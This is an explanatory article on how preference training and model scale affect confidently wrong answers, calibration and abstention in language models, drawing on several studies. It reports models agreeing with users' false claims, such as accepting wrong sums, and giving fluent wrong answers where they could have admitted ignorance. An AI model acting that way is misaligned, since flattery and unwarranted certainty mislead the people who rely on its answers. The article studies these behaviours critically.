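# Persistence of confidently wrong answers in preference-trained language models as they scale

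## What preference training is and what counts as a persistent confident error

Large language models produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Companies that release them as chatbots usually train them in several stages. One of the later stages, called preference training, rewards the answers that people prefer. It makes the models more useful, but many researchers suspect that it also leads them to give wrong answers that sound certain, and that this problem persists as the models grow more capable.

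Suppose a user asks a preference-trained model where a minor nineteenth-century botanist was born. The model's output is Lyon, but the botanist came from Geneva. The answer includes a street, a father in the silk trade and the year the family moved away, all without a "probably". When the user asks again, the answer is still Lyon.

The case is invented, but similar examples of each part have been documented. People often conflate three claims about a case like this: that the model made a mistake, that it made the mistake confidently, and that preference training caused the confidence. Evidence of a mistake is not evidence that preference training caused the confidence. Models with no preference training also get facts wrong, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that some of this is close to unavoidable. If 20% of the birthdays in the training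 text appear there only once, they expect a model trained on that text alone to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

### The training stages

Developers first pretrain a network to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text but has no particular tendency to answer questions. All training after that is called post-training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes in detail the version OpenAI used to turn its base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

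OpenAI began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example answers, using a dataset of about 13,000 prompts. Labelers then ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The roughly 40 contractors OpenAI hired for labeling agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so the training labels were noisy.

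A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. It reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. The Bradley-Terry formula connects the numbers to the choices:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers, $r$ is the reward, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. The left side is the chance that a labeler prefers $y_1$. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Training adjusts $r$ to make the labelers' choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ averaged over the data, where $y_w$ is the winning answer and $y_l$ the losing one. The loss doesn't include the labeler's reason for choosing, so an answer that won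 because it was correct is treated the same as one that won because it sounded correct.

In the last stage the language model writes answers to fresh prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT, with no human labels), the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called PPO raises the probability of answers that score above average. This whole procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write its objective as

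$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model it started from. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and the model's own answers. The KL term measures how far the two models' probabilities have drifted apart, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. The penalty is there because the reward model is accurate only on answers resembling those it learned from. Without the penalty, training can push the language model toward strange text that scores well, or toward a single high-scoring answer every time.

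Preference-training methods vary between developers. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic skipped the separate SFT stage. Their crowdworkers picked the "more helpful and honest" of two replies, but the researchers did not make honesty an explicit focus because they thought other techniques might suit it better. OpenAI prioritized helpfulness to the user during InstructGPT's training and asked labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. In both projects the reward was a proxy for what the developers wanted, and correctness counted only to the extent that raters noticed it and cared about it.

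Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the objective has an exact solution, in which the best model's probability for an answer is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving this for the reward gives $\beta \log (\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x))$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels, and what remains is a loss on the language model itself:

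$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is now the average over the dataset of comparisons, and the ratio $\rho(y)$ measures how much training has raised or lowered the probability of answer $y$. At the start, the two models are identical, so both ratios equal 1 and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer while halving that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.626. The loss keeps falling as the two ratios move further apart, however large the gap, which is one reason some theorists think such objectives favor confident errors.

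Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human preference with an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests, and uses PPO or the related algorithm GRPO. A persuasive wrong answer gets no reward if the check is sound, but models trained with RLVR can still make confident errors. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested successive versions of Tülu 3, an openly documented model built on Llama 3.1 8B, on 22,267 factual questions. After DPO, the model gave 621 wrong answers with a token probability of at least 95%. After a further stage of RLVR, it gave 852. Right answers at that level also rose, from 21.3% to 24.6% of questions. Because the RLVR stage followed DPO, the comparison cannot show the effect of RLVR alone.

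### Measuring confidence

In the botanist case, "confident" could mean three things, each measured differently: the model gave the token "Lyon" a high probability, it would have stated a high percentage if the user had asked how sure it was, or its answer contained no hedges.

Token probability comes from inside the model, and even here researchers have options. Huang and colleagues use the geometric mean over all $T$ tokens of an answer,

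$$\bar{p} = \big(p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_T\big)^{1/T}$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the model gave to the token at position $t$, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, use the probability of the first answer token, the gap between the two likeliest first tokens, and semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. Take a name of three tokens with probabilities 0.60, 0.99 and 0.99. Its first-token confidence is 60%, but its geometric mean is 84%, because once the first syllable is out the rest of the name is nearly automatic.

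Answer length also affects how many errors count as confident. Huang and colleagues tested an SFT model that answered in sentences of around a dozen tokens, and found only 13 errors above their 95% threshold, compared with 186 for its base model. They attribute this to ordinary filler words, whose moderate probabilities lower the average, rather than to the model being less confident in its answers. At an 80% threshold, the SFT model had more confident errors than the base model.

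A model generates a stated confidence such as "90%" the same way it generates any other text, so the figure can reflect habits of phrasing as easily as the odds of being right. For example, in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models had to match three written answers to writers of different ages. Three of the models averaged between 0.69 and 1.05 correct matches per session, where random matching averages one, but their mean stated confidence ran from 73% to 88%.

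Wording is partly a matter of style, and preference training changes style directly. A model can stop writing "I think" while the token probabilities of its answers stay the same. It can also write "possibly Lyon" in every sample, so the wording is hedged even though the answer is very stable.

The share of errors that count as confident can depend heavily on how confidence is measured. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls an error high-belief when the model's confidence in it exceeds its average confidence in its correct answers. Of Qwen2.5-7B's errors on a trivia benchmark, 20.8% met that test by token probability and 77.8% by the model's stated confidence.

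### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy: of the answers a calibrated model gives at 70% confidence, 70% are right. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort $N$ answers into $M$ groups of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps by group size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

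Here $B_m$ is the $m$-th group, $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in it, and acc and conf are its accuracy and mean confidence. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers at 60% confidence, of which 24 are right. The first group is right 75% of the time, a gap of 0.15. The second is right 60% of the time, so it has no gap. ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.09.

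Even a perfectly calibrated model makes some confident errors. In this example, perfect calibration would still have left six wrong answers in the 90% group, so only the nine extra errors are a sign of miscalibration. A model can also have a low ECE and useless confidence scores. If the model had assigned 69% confidence (its overall accuracy) to all 100 answers, its ECE would be zero, but the scores would not help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones.

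Different measures can give different amounts of overconfidence but the same direction. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) used three methods to ask models explicitly for their confidence, and found instruction-tuned models worse calibrated than base models with each method. But "instruction-tuned" covers whatever post-training a developer applied, often both SFT and preference training, so such a comparison cannot show which stage made calibration worse.

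### Persistence and scale

"The model repeats the error" is also ambiguous. A wrong answer can persist in a larger model, so that the 70-billion-parameter version answers "Lyon" just as the 8-billion one did. It can persist under repeated sampling, in which researchers ask one model the same question many times in fresh conversations with some randomness in the output. Or it can persist after a challenge, when a user asks "are you sure?" or presents counterevidence.

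Fluent errors often change when the model is asked the same question again. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the first author's birthday, with an instruction to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates, any of which would have looked like knowledge on its own. Huang and colleagues took errors with token probabilities of at least 95%, drew ten new answers for each question, and found that 68.4% of the errors recurred with the same false name. Errors can also change when challenged. The Independent (2023) reported that researchers asked two copies of ChatGPT where the MIT professor Tomas Lozano-Perez was born. One answered Spain and the other Cuba, and the copy that wrongly answered Spain dropped that answer as soon as the two had to debate.

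If the user in the opening case had asked again in the same conversation, a repeated answer would be weaker evidence of a persistent error than it seems, because the model's first answer would be part of the text it was continuing. A model that repeats a wrong answer may also still have the right information. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, describe a model that names Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York City, yet gives a conflicting birthplace when asked directly where she was born.

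Scale can mean the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a network) within a single model family, as when Simhi and colleagues compare Gemma 2 at 9 and 27 billion parameters. It can also mean the succession of releases, where a newer model usually differs in data and training and may not be larger. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 both come in an 8-billion-parameter version, so parameter count cannot explain a difference between those two versions. Published comparisons sometimes mix the two meanings. Xu and colleagues compare Llama 3.1 at 8 billion parameters with Llama 3.3 at 70 billion, while their Qwen2.5 models share one release and differ mainly in size.

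### Why the choice of measure matters

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions, and each may abstain, that is, decline to answer or admit that it does not know.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 70 |
| Wrong | 30 | 28 |
| Abstained | 20 | 2 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 30% | 28% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 37.5% | 28.6% |
| Wrong, as a share of all responses that were not right | 60% | 93% |

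B is the better model by most standards. It gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones, so it would stay ahead of A however heavily wrong answers were penalized. But when A fails to produce the right answer, it responds that it doesn't know in 40% of cases, and B almost never does. The first two percentages show how often a chatbot misleads people. The last row measures what a model does when it does not have the answer, and this can get worse while everything else improves.

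Something similar happens in Xu and colleagues' real trivia data for Qwen2.5, where the change in high-belief errors from 7 to 72 billion parameters depends on the measure of confidence and on the denominator. One measure, agreement across samples, is the share of repeated answers that match. Another, P(True), is the probability the model gives to its answer being true when asked to judge it.

| Measure of confidence | Share of all errors, 7B → 72B | Share of all questions, 7B → 72B |
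|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 20.8% → 23.4% | 8.3% → 5.8% |
| Agreement across samples | 32.1% → 41.9% | 12.8% → 10.4% |
| P(True) | 48.6% → 71.9% | 19.4% → 17.8% |
| Stated percentage | 77.8% → 29.8% | 31.0% → 7.4% |

High-belief errors fell as a share of all questions on every measure, but as a share of errors they rose on three measures and dropped steeply on the fourth. A paper that reported only one of these results could conclude either that the problem grows with model size or that it shrinks. Some of the change may also come from the threshold for "high-belief", which was each model's own average confidence on the questions it answered correctly and so varied between models.

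## Comparisons across model sizes

The best-known claim that scale makes the problem worse comes from Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues' *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), and it rests on a measure like the one in the last row of the table for models A and B. They found that larger and more heavily trained models were right more often. But when those models failed, they usually gave a plausible wrong answer, whereas earlier models had often given no answer.

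### The *Nature* study

The study covered three families: OpenAI's GPT models from GPT-3 to GPT-4, Meta's LLaMA models, and BLOOM, from the open research collaboration BigScience. Each family included base models and versions trained further to follow instructions. The researchers called growth in size, data and computing power "scaling up" and the later training "shaping up". Shaping up includes ordinary fine-tuning as well as training on human feedback.

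The five tasks were adding numbers, unscrambling anagrams, answering geography questions about nearby cities, answering science questions, and transforming information, such as rewriting a date in another format. The researchers roughly measured difficulty within each task, using features such as the number of carries in a sum, the number of letters in an anagram or the obscurity of a town. They also asked people how hard the questions seemed, and the ratings broadly agreed with these measures. The models mostly did worse on the questions that people found hard.

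The researchers then sorted the responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Avoidant responses include both "I don't know" and text that never addresses the question, which base models often produce.

Accuracy rose with model size and further training, while avoidance fell so far that GPT-4 answered almost every question. Some of the answers that replaced avoidance were right and some were wrong. Among responses that were not correct, the share that were wrong rather than avoidant grew with model size and passed 60% in several of the fine-tuned models. The models also did not become much more cautious as questions got harder. Their avoidance rarely rose faster than their errors, whereas a person who knows a subject slightly will usually decline its hardest questions.

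The larger models also still made errors on easy questions. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, a researcher at the Open University of Catalonia, told Science Media Centre Spain that the larger models become less reliable on simpler questions. The paper makes the slightly narrower claim that scaling up did not create any range of easy questions where a user could safely stop checking the answers.

To test whether users would notice the errors, the researchers showed people the models' responses and asked them to judge each as correct, incorrect or avoidant. Participants mistook wrong answers for right ones roughly 10% to 40% of the time, on both easy and hard questions. This makes the fall in avoidance a problem, because users don't have to check an "I don't know" for errors.

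### Objections to the study

The study measured confidence only by the absence of hedging or refusal, not by token probability or stated percentage.

A more serious difficulty is that size and training vary together. The small GPT models in the comparison are base models from 2020, while GPT-4 was trained with human feedback and OpenAI has never disclosed its size. A difference between them could come from size, training, or better data. The other two families allow cleaner comparisons because they include base and fine-tuned versions at the same size, but the fine-tuning differs. Meta used RLHF for its Llama 2 chat models, whereas BigScience fine-tuned BLOOM on a large collection of existing language tasks with written instructions and no preference data. If avoidance falls in both, preference training can't be the only reason, since any training that teaches a model to answer questions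 will reduce off-topic responses.

A base model that replies to a sum with three more sums has avoided answering, but it has not recognised the limits of its knowledge. Replacing that reply with a wrong total therefore makes the model more misleading without making it less cautious.

The models are also old, the newest being a 2023 version of GPT-4, several generations behind current commercial models. Zhou and colleagues tried to address this objection with notes on o1-mini, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, which they could not cover in the paper. For example, o1-preview recovered "electroluminescence" from a scrambled string of 19 letters but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy", and o1-mini gave a wrong answer after working on a problem for 103 seconds. The failures to abstain came from the hardest 1% of tasks in each domain. The notes show that these behaviours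 persisted in later models, including ones that reason at length before answering, but a few dozen selected examples cannot establish how often they occurred or whether they had become rarer.

### Earlier findings on truthfulness and sycophancy

The idea that larger models might be less truthful is older than the *Nature* paper and began with models that had no preference training. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote the 817 questions in *TruthfulQA*, which some people answer falsely because of a superstition or popular misconception. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model gave a description of a mirror, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

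They counted an answer as truthful if it avoided asserting anything false, so "No comment" was truthful but uninformative. The largest models were generally the least truthful. Their published scores can be split three ways, which shows where the change came from:

| Family | Sizes compared | True and informative | True but uninformative | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 350M → 175B | 14.2% → 18.2% | 22.8% → 2.2% | 63.0% → 79.6% |
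| GPT-Neo/J | 125M → 6B | 10.3% → 18.2% | 33.3% → 8.6% | 56.4% → 73.2% |
| GPT-2 | 117M → 1.5B | 12.4% → 20.8% | 23.0% → 8.5% | 64.6% → 70.7% |
| UnifiedQA | 60M → 2.8B | 8.0% → 19.1% | 50.0% → 34.9% | 42.0% → 46.0% |

The larger model in every family gave more answers that were both true and informative. It also gave more false answers, because it gave fewer non-answers. In GPT-3, non-answers fell by 20.6 percentage points, while true and informative answers rose by 4.0 points and false answers by 16.6. Three years later, Zhou and colleagues found a similar shift in newer models on ordinary tasks.

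Three of these families are base models, and UnifiedQA is fine-tuned on question-answering datasets. Lin and colleagues attribute the trend to pretraining. A model that predicts web text better assigns higher probability to what people commonly write, and people commonly write false answers to these questions. To check whether the questions' odd phrasing was the cause, they changed one to three words in each to make it ordinary trivia. On those versions, truthfulness improved with model size.

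However, the researchers selected 437 of the questions by testing candidates on the largest GPT-3 model and discarding those it consistently answered correctly, which biases the comparison against that model. On the other 380, unfiltered questions, its average truth score was still below that of the smallest GPT-3 model (0.284 against 0.378), but slightly above that of the 6.7-billion-parameter version (0.258).

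In an appendix on models released after the benchmark, Lin and colleagues reported that the trend reversed among the largest InstructGPT, Gopher and Anthropic models, with truthfulness rising with size. InstructGPT had received preference training, Gopher had more heavily filtered pretraining data, and Anthropic had trained its model to behave as if it always had a prompt asking for honest answers. Without that step, Anthropic's model became less truthful with size, as GPT-3 had. The gains were slow at first. A straight-line projection put an InstructGPT model with $10^{20}$ parameters at only 48% on the multiple-choice version, against 95% for a human.

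Much smaller models have since passed that figure. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested Qwen2.5 models on a multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA and found that accuracy rose from 22.4% at 0.5 billion parameters to 78.5% at 14 billion. Shen first had to repair this form of the test, because the correct option always came first and a model that always chose the first letter would have scored 100%. The repaired scores are not directly comparable with the older ones, which came from the probabilities of whole answers. Newer models may also have seen the questions in training, since they have been public since 2021. Even so, the size trend has reversed. *Inverse Scaling*, a 2023 study of tasks on which larger models did worse, found several such reversals and concluded that these trends are a poor guide to the behaviour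 of still larger models.

Perez and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, found that larger Anthropic models, up to 52 billion parameters, were more sycophantic, meaning that they repeated a user's stated views more often. RLHF did not reduce this tendency and sometimes increased it. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, found the same size trend in Google's PaLM, where agreement with the user rose by 19.8% from 8 to 62 billion parameters and by another 10.0% from 62 to 540 billion. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter model on instructions, without any preference data, raised agreement by 26.0%.

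The questions in those tests were matters of opinion with no correct answer, so Wei and colleagues added false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. The instruction-tuned models, except the smallest, rejected these sums almost every time when asked neutrally, but tended to accept them when the user claimed to agree with them. Ignorance doesn't cause this kind of wrong answer, so more knowledge won't remove it.

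The size trend did not hold for every developer's models. *openai base models are not sycophantic at any size*, a post on the Alignment Forum, applied one of Anthropic's tests to OpenAI's models. The base model davinci agreed with the user 56.7% of the time and its replacement, davinci-002, 52.6%, where 50% would mean no preference. Two fine-tuned models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, were sycophantic. Size was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for sycophancy, and what a developer put into the training data seems to have mattered more.

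### Abstention across sizes in newer models

If larger models looked less cautious only because they had stopped rambling, a comparison among models that all respond properly should show a different pattern. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) makes such a comparison, using 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer directly. Some questions have no known answer, some rest on a false premise and some leave out necessary information. For example, one asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without giving the dog's weight.

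The main score is abstention recall, the share of such questions on which the model did not give a definite answer. Admitting ignorance, asking for clarification and pointing out a problem with the question all counted as abstaining. A second language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Models rarely abstained on questions they should have answered, so a high score did not simply reflect a habit of refusing.

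Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct models scored 0.66 on abstention at 8 billion parameters, 0.64 at 70 billion and 0.68 at 405 billion. The largest model is about fifty times the size of the smallest but scored only 0.02 higher. The researchers concluded that scale has almost no effect on abstention.

Their own data contain a partial exception. They also tested Tülu 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, at two sizes and after each stage of its training. The average scores were:

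| Model | Recall, 8B | Recall, 70B | Accuracy, 8B | Accuracy, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Tülu 3 after RLVR | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct (Meta) | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

The finding that scale does not help reflects one developer's post-training, Meta's. In Tülu, the larger model abstained much more reliably than the smaller one, by 0.14 after both SFT and DPO. Meta's models did not improve with size because the 8-billion-parameter version already abstained about as well as the 70-billion-parameter version of either series. Two 8-billion-parameter models built on the same base differ by 0.13 after DPO-style training by different developers, nearly as much as the effect of size in Tülu.

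DPO also raised abstention by 0.10 at both sizes. This counts against the view that preference training always teaches models to answer when they should not. But Tülu's post-training data included the training portion of CoCoNot, one of the benchmark's own sources, so the models had practised on similar questions and the result is not a clean test of preference training in general. Despite the average gain, Tülu's post-training made abstention worse than in the base model on questions with missing context, like the one about the dog. Most of the decline happened at the SFT stage.

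Kirichenko and colleagues found larger changes with size held constant when they compared two models fine-tuned for long chains of reasoning with the instruction-tuned models they were built on. Recall fell from 0.66 to 0.46 in a 70-billion-parameter pair based on Llama 3.3, and from 0.71 to 0.43 in a 32-billion-parameter pair based on Qwen2.5, while accuracy rose in both. Sometimes the chain of reasoning contained doubts that the final answer left out. The reasoning models were fine-tuned on worked solutions rather than human preferences, so models can also learn to give unduly definite answers from this kind of training.

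### Calibration across sizes

Calibration shows a more favourable trend. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, measured confidence in five open models on seven benchmarks. On multiple-choice and classification tasks they used the probability of the chosen label, divided by the total probability of all the allowed labels. On maths and trivia, they asked the model whether its own answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Two families appear at two sizes:

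| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.4% | 0.116 | 0.810 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.1% | 0.256 | 0.749 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 81.7% | 0.159 | 0.786 |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

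ECE fell by nearly a third in Qwen3 and by more than a third in Gemma 3. But the larger models were also right more often, and that alone narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy in an overconfident model. In Gemma 3, accuracy rose by 9.7 percentage points and ECE fell by 0.097, as would happen if confidence had not changed. In Qwen3, ECE fell by less than accuracy rose. On one benchmark, which involved sorting news articles by topic, the larger Qwen3 model was 2.1 points less accurate than the smaller one, and its ECE was 0.023 higher. Xie and colleagues similarly note that a gain in accuracy from training lowers ECE mechanically without correcting the confidence scores.

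The two Qwen3 models differ in architecture as well as size, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of size. The 4-billion-parameter model uses all its parameters for every token, while the 30-billion-parameter model is a mixture-of-experts model that activates only some of them.

Shen found the mechanism more directly in stated confidence. Eleven instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters answered science questions and TruthfulQA, rating their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Median confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model and task, regardless of size. As accuracy rose toward that level with model size, expected calibration error (ECE) fell.

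If a model is overconfident throughout, ECE equals its mean confidence minus its accuracy, so adding accuracy back gives an estimate of the mean confidence. For Gemma 3 on TruthfulQA this works out as follows:

| Gemma 3 | Accuracy | ECE | Implied mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 23.7% | 0.675 | 91% |
| 4B | 41.2% | 0.541 | 95% |
| 12B | 67.1% | 0.262 | 93% |

The 1-billion-parameter model did about as well as guessing, but it was roughly as confident as if it were right two-thirds of the time.

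### Why calibration can improve while abstention stands still

Suppose a small model gives 100 answers, each with 90% confidence, and gets 55 right. A larger model does the same and gets 80 right. Expected calibration error (ECE) falls from 0.35 to 0.10, and confident errors fall from 45 to 20. Neither model abstains, and both give their wrong answers the same 90% confidence as their right ones, so users of the larger model see fewer errors but are no better able to recognise them from its confidence.

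To abstain at the right moments, a model needs a signal that is lower when it is about to be wrong, and it needs a habit of turning a low signal into "I don't know". Lower ECE guarantees neither. Shen gives a short proof of the first half of this. Let $c_i$ be the confidence attached to answer $i$, and let $g$ be any correction that preserves order, so that higher confidence before the correction is still higher after it. For any cutoff $\tau$,

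$$\{i : g(c_i) \ge g(\tau)\} = \{i : c_i \ge \tau\}$$

The answers that pass the corrected cutoff (left side) are the same ones that passed the original cutoff (right side). This kind of correction can make the confidence percentages accurate, but it can't change AUROC or which errors pass the cutoff at a given rate of answering.

Qwen2.5-0.5B answered 33.7% of the science questions correctly, with an ECE of 0.497. Shen fitted a correction called Platt scaling on 200 held-out questions, and ECE fell to 0.022, but AUROC stayed at 0.522. A user could correctly infer from the corrected scores that the model is usually wrong, but the scores would give almost no help in picking out the third of its answers that were right.

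Larger models have somewhat better confidence signals, but the gains are uneven. In Shen's tests, AUROC on TruthfulQA rose from 0.477 to 0.629 across the Qwen2.5 sizes, but Gemma 3 12B, which got 89.2% of the science questions right, had an AUROC of only 0.509 on them. Shen also tested whether the same 200 questions could establish, with 95% statistical assurance, a confidence cutoff above which the error rate stays below 20%. Only three of the 22 combinations of model and task passed, all with Qwen2.5 at 7 or 14 billion parameters. One was the 14-billion model on TruthfulQA, which could answer 43.6% of the questions under this rule and was wrong on 14.2% of those. With a limit of 10%, none passed. So size can make selective answering possible, but without the externally imposed cutoff, the 14-billion model would have answered every question.

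Post-training determines whether a model acts on its own uncertainty. This is why, in *AbstentionBench*, Meta's model with 8 billion parameters matched its model with 405 billion, while a Tülu model with 8 billion did much worse than the 70-billion version.

The two kinds of test also measure different things, which accounts for some of the apparent conflict. Calibration benchmarks use questions with known answers, so extra knowledge raises accuracy and lowers ECE. In *AbstentionBench*, much of the difficulty is noticing that a question is defective. A larger model may have more information about prednisone, but the dog's weight is still missing from the question. Kirichenko and colleagues found that more accurate models abstained more on maths problems with missing information, but less on questions whose answers had changed since training. Their benchmark provides little evidence about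 the botanist case, where an answer exists but the model lacks it.

### Size with training held fixed

To separate the effects of model size and preference training, researchers would need to train base models of several sizes from one family on the same preference data with the same settings, and count confidently wrong answers before and after. No study published in 2026 appears to have done this.

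The closest studies each address only part of the question. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) applied a single training method, a form of distillation designed to correct overconfidence, to Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Even the smallest model became better calibrated than under the uncorrected version of the method, which shows that small models can learn to report lower confidence. It doesn't show that ordinary preference training would have the same effect at every size. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared nine released models and found no clear relation between size and results on most of its tests of whether a model's probabilities are consistent with one another. The exception was sensitivity to small changes in a prompt. Over 16 samples, the wording of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model varied 40% more than that of the 70-billion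 version. Greater consistency is useful when the answer is right, but it would also make a wrong answer look better founded to a user who asked twice.

Tülu 3 allows a closer comparison because both sizes went through the same sequence of SFT, DPO and RLVR, though not necessarily with identical data and settings. However, its abstention scores don't measure how much probability the models put on their errors. Counts of confident errors are available for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, but two neighbouring sizes are weak evidence of a trend. Xu and colleagues tested a wider range of sizes with Qwen2.5 and found that high-belief errors fell with size as a share of all questions. Those models had already been post-trained, so the results cannot show whether preference training slowed the fall.

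## Measurements of released models

The models in those size comparisons are open, and most are far weaker than the commercial systems people use. The companies behind the strongest systems publish little about their size or training, so outsiders can only test the finished product. These tests reveal little about causes, but they can show whether the most capable models of late 2026 still give wrong answers when they could have said they didn't know. On questions they don't answer correctly, some models give a wrong answer more than half the time, while others almost never do.

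### How AA-Omniscience counts errors

Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The questions cover 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. In October 2026 the company moved to version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. For this version, it removed questions that had become too easy and 600 that it had already published, fixed ambiguous ones and added new ones, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

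Models answer without web search or other tools. A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, grades each response as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. The net score adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for an abstention. It runs from −100 to 100, and zero means as many wrong answers as right ones. Guessing when a model is more likely to be wrong than right therefore lowers its net score on average, whereas it could raise the score on a test that counts only right answers.

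The hallucination rate is a separate figure. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

$$H = \frac{I}{I + P + N}$$

where $I$ is the number of incorrect answers, $P$ the number of partial answers and $N$ the number of questions not attempted. Right answers don't appear anywhere in the formula. It is the measure in the last row of the table for models A and B, so a model that learns the answers to questions it used to decline gets a higher rate without making any new errors.

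"Confident" here means only that the model answered when it could have abstained. The grades don't include token probabilities or the model's stated confidence. In another test, HLE-Diamond, Artificial Analysis asks for a confidence score with each answer but reports only accuracy scores.

Models may have seen a public benchmark's questions in training. Artificial Analysis compared net scores on its public and private questions across 86 models and found an average difference of 0.2 points and a correlation of 0.991. If developers had trained on the public questions, their models should have done noticeably better on them.

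### The strongest models in late 2026

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced on November 9, has the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience, at 79%, and the highest net score, at 67. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported much higher rates for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at 50% each.

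The net score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so readers can work out figures that the company doesn't state. Fable 5.2's score of 67 with 79% accuracy implies that it got about 12% of questions wrong. Its hallucination rate, the proportion of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it did not get right, was therefore roughly 57% (between 51% and 63%, given the rounding). The table gives the same calculation for four models. The words in brackets are reasoning settings, which control how much a model works on a question before answering. The last column treats partial answers as no answer.

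| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, share of all questions | Wrong, share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | 2% | 4% |
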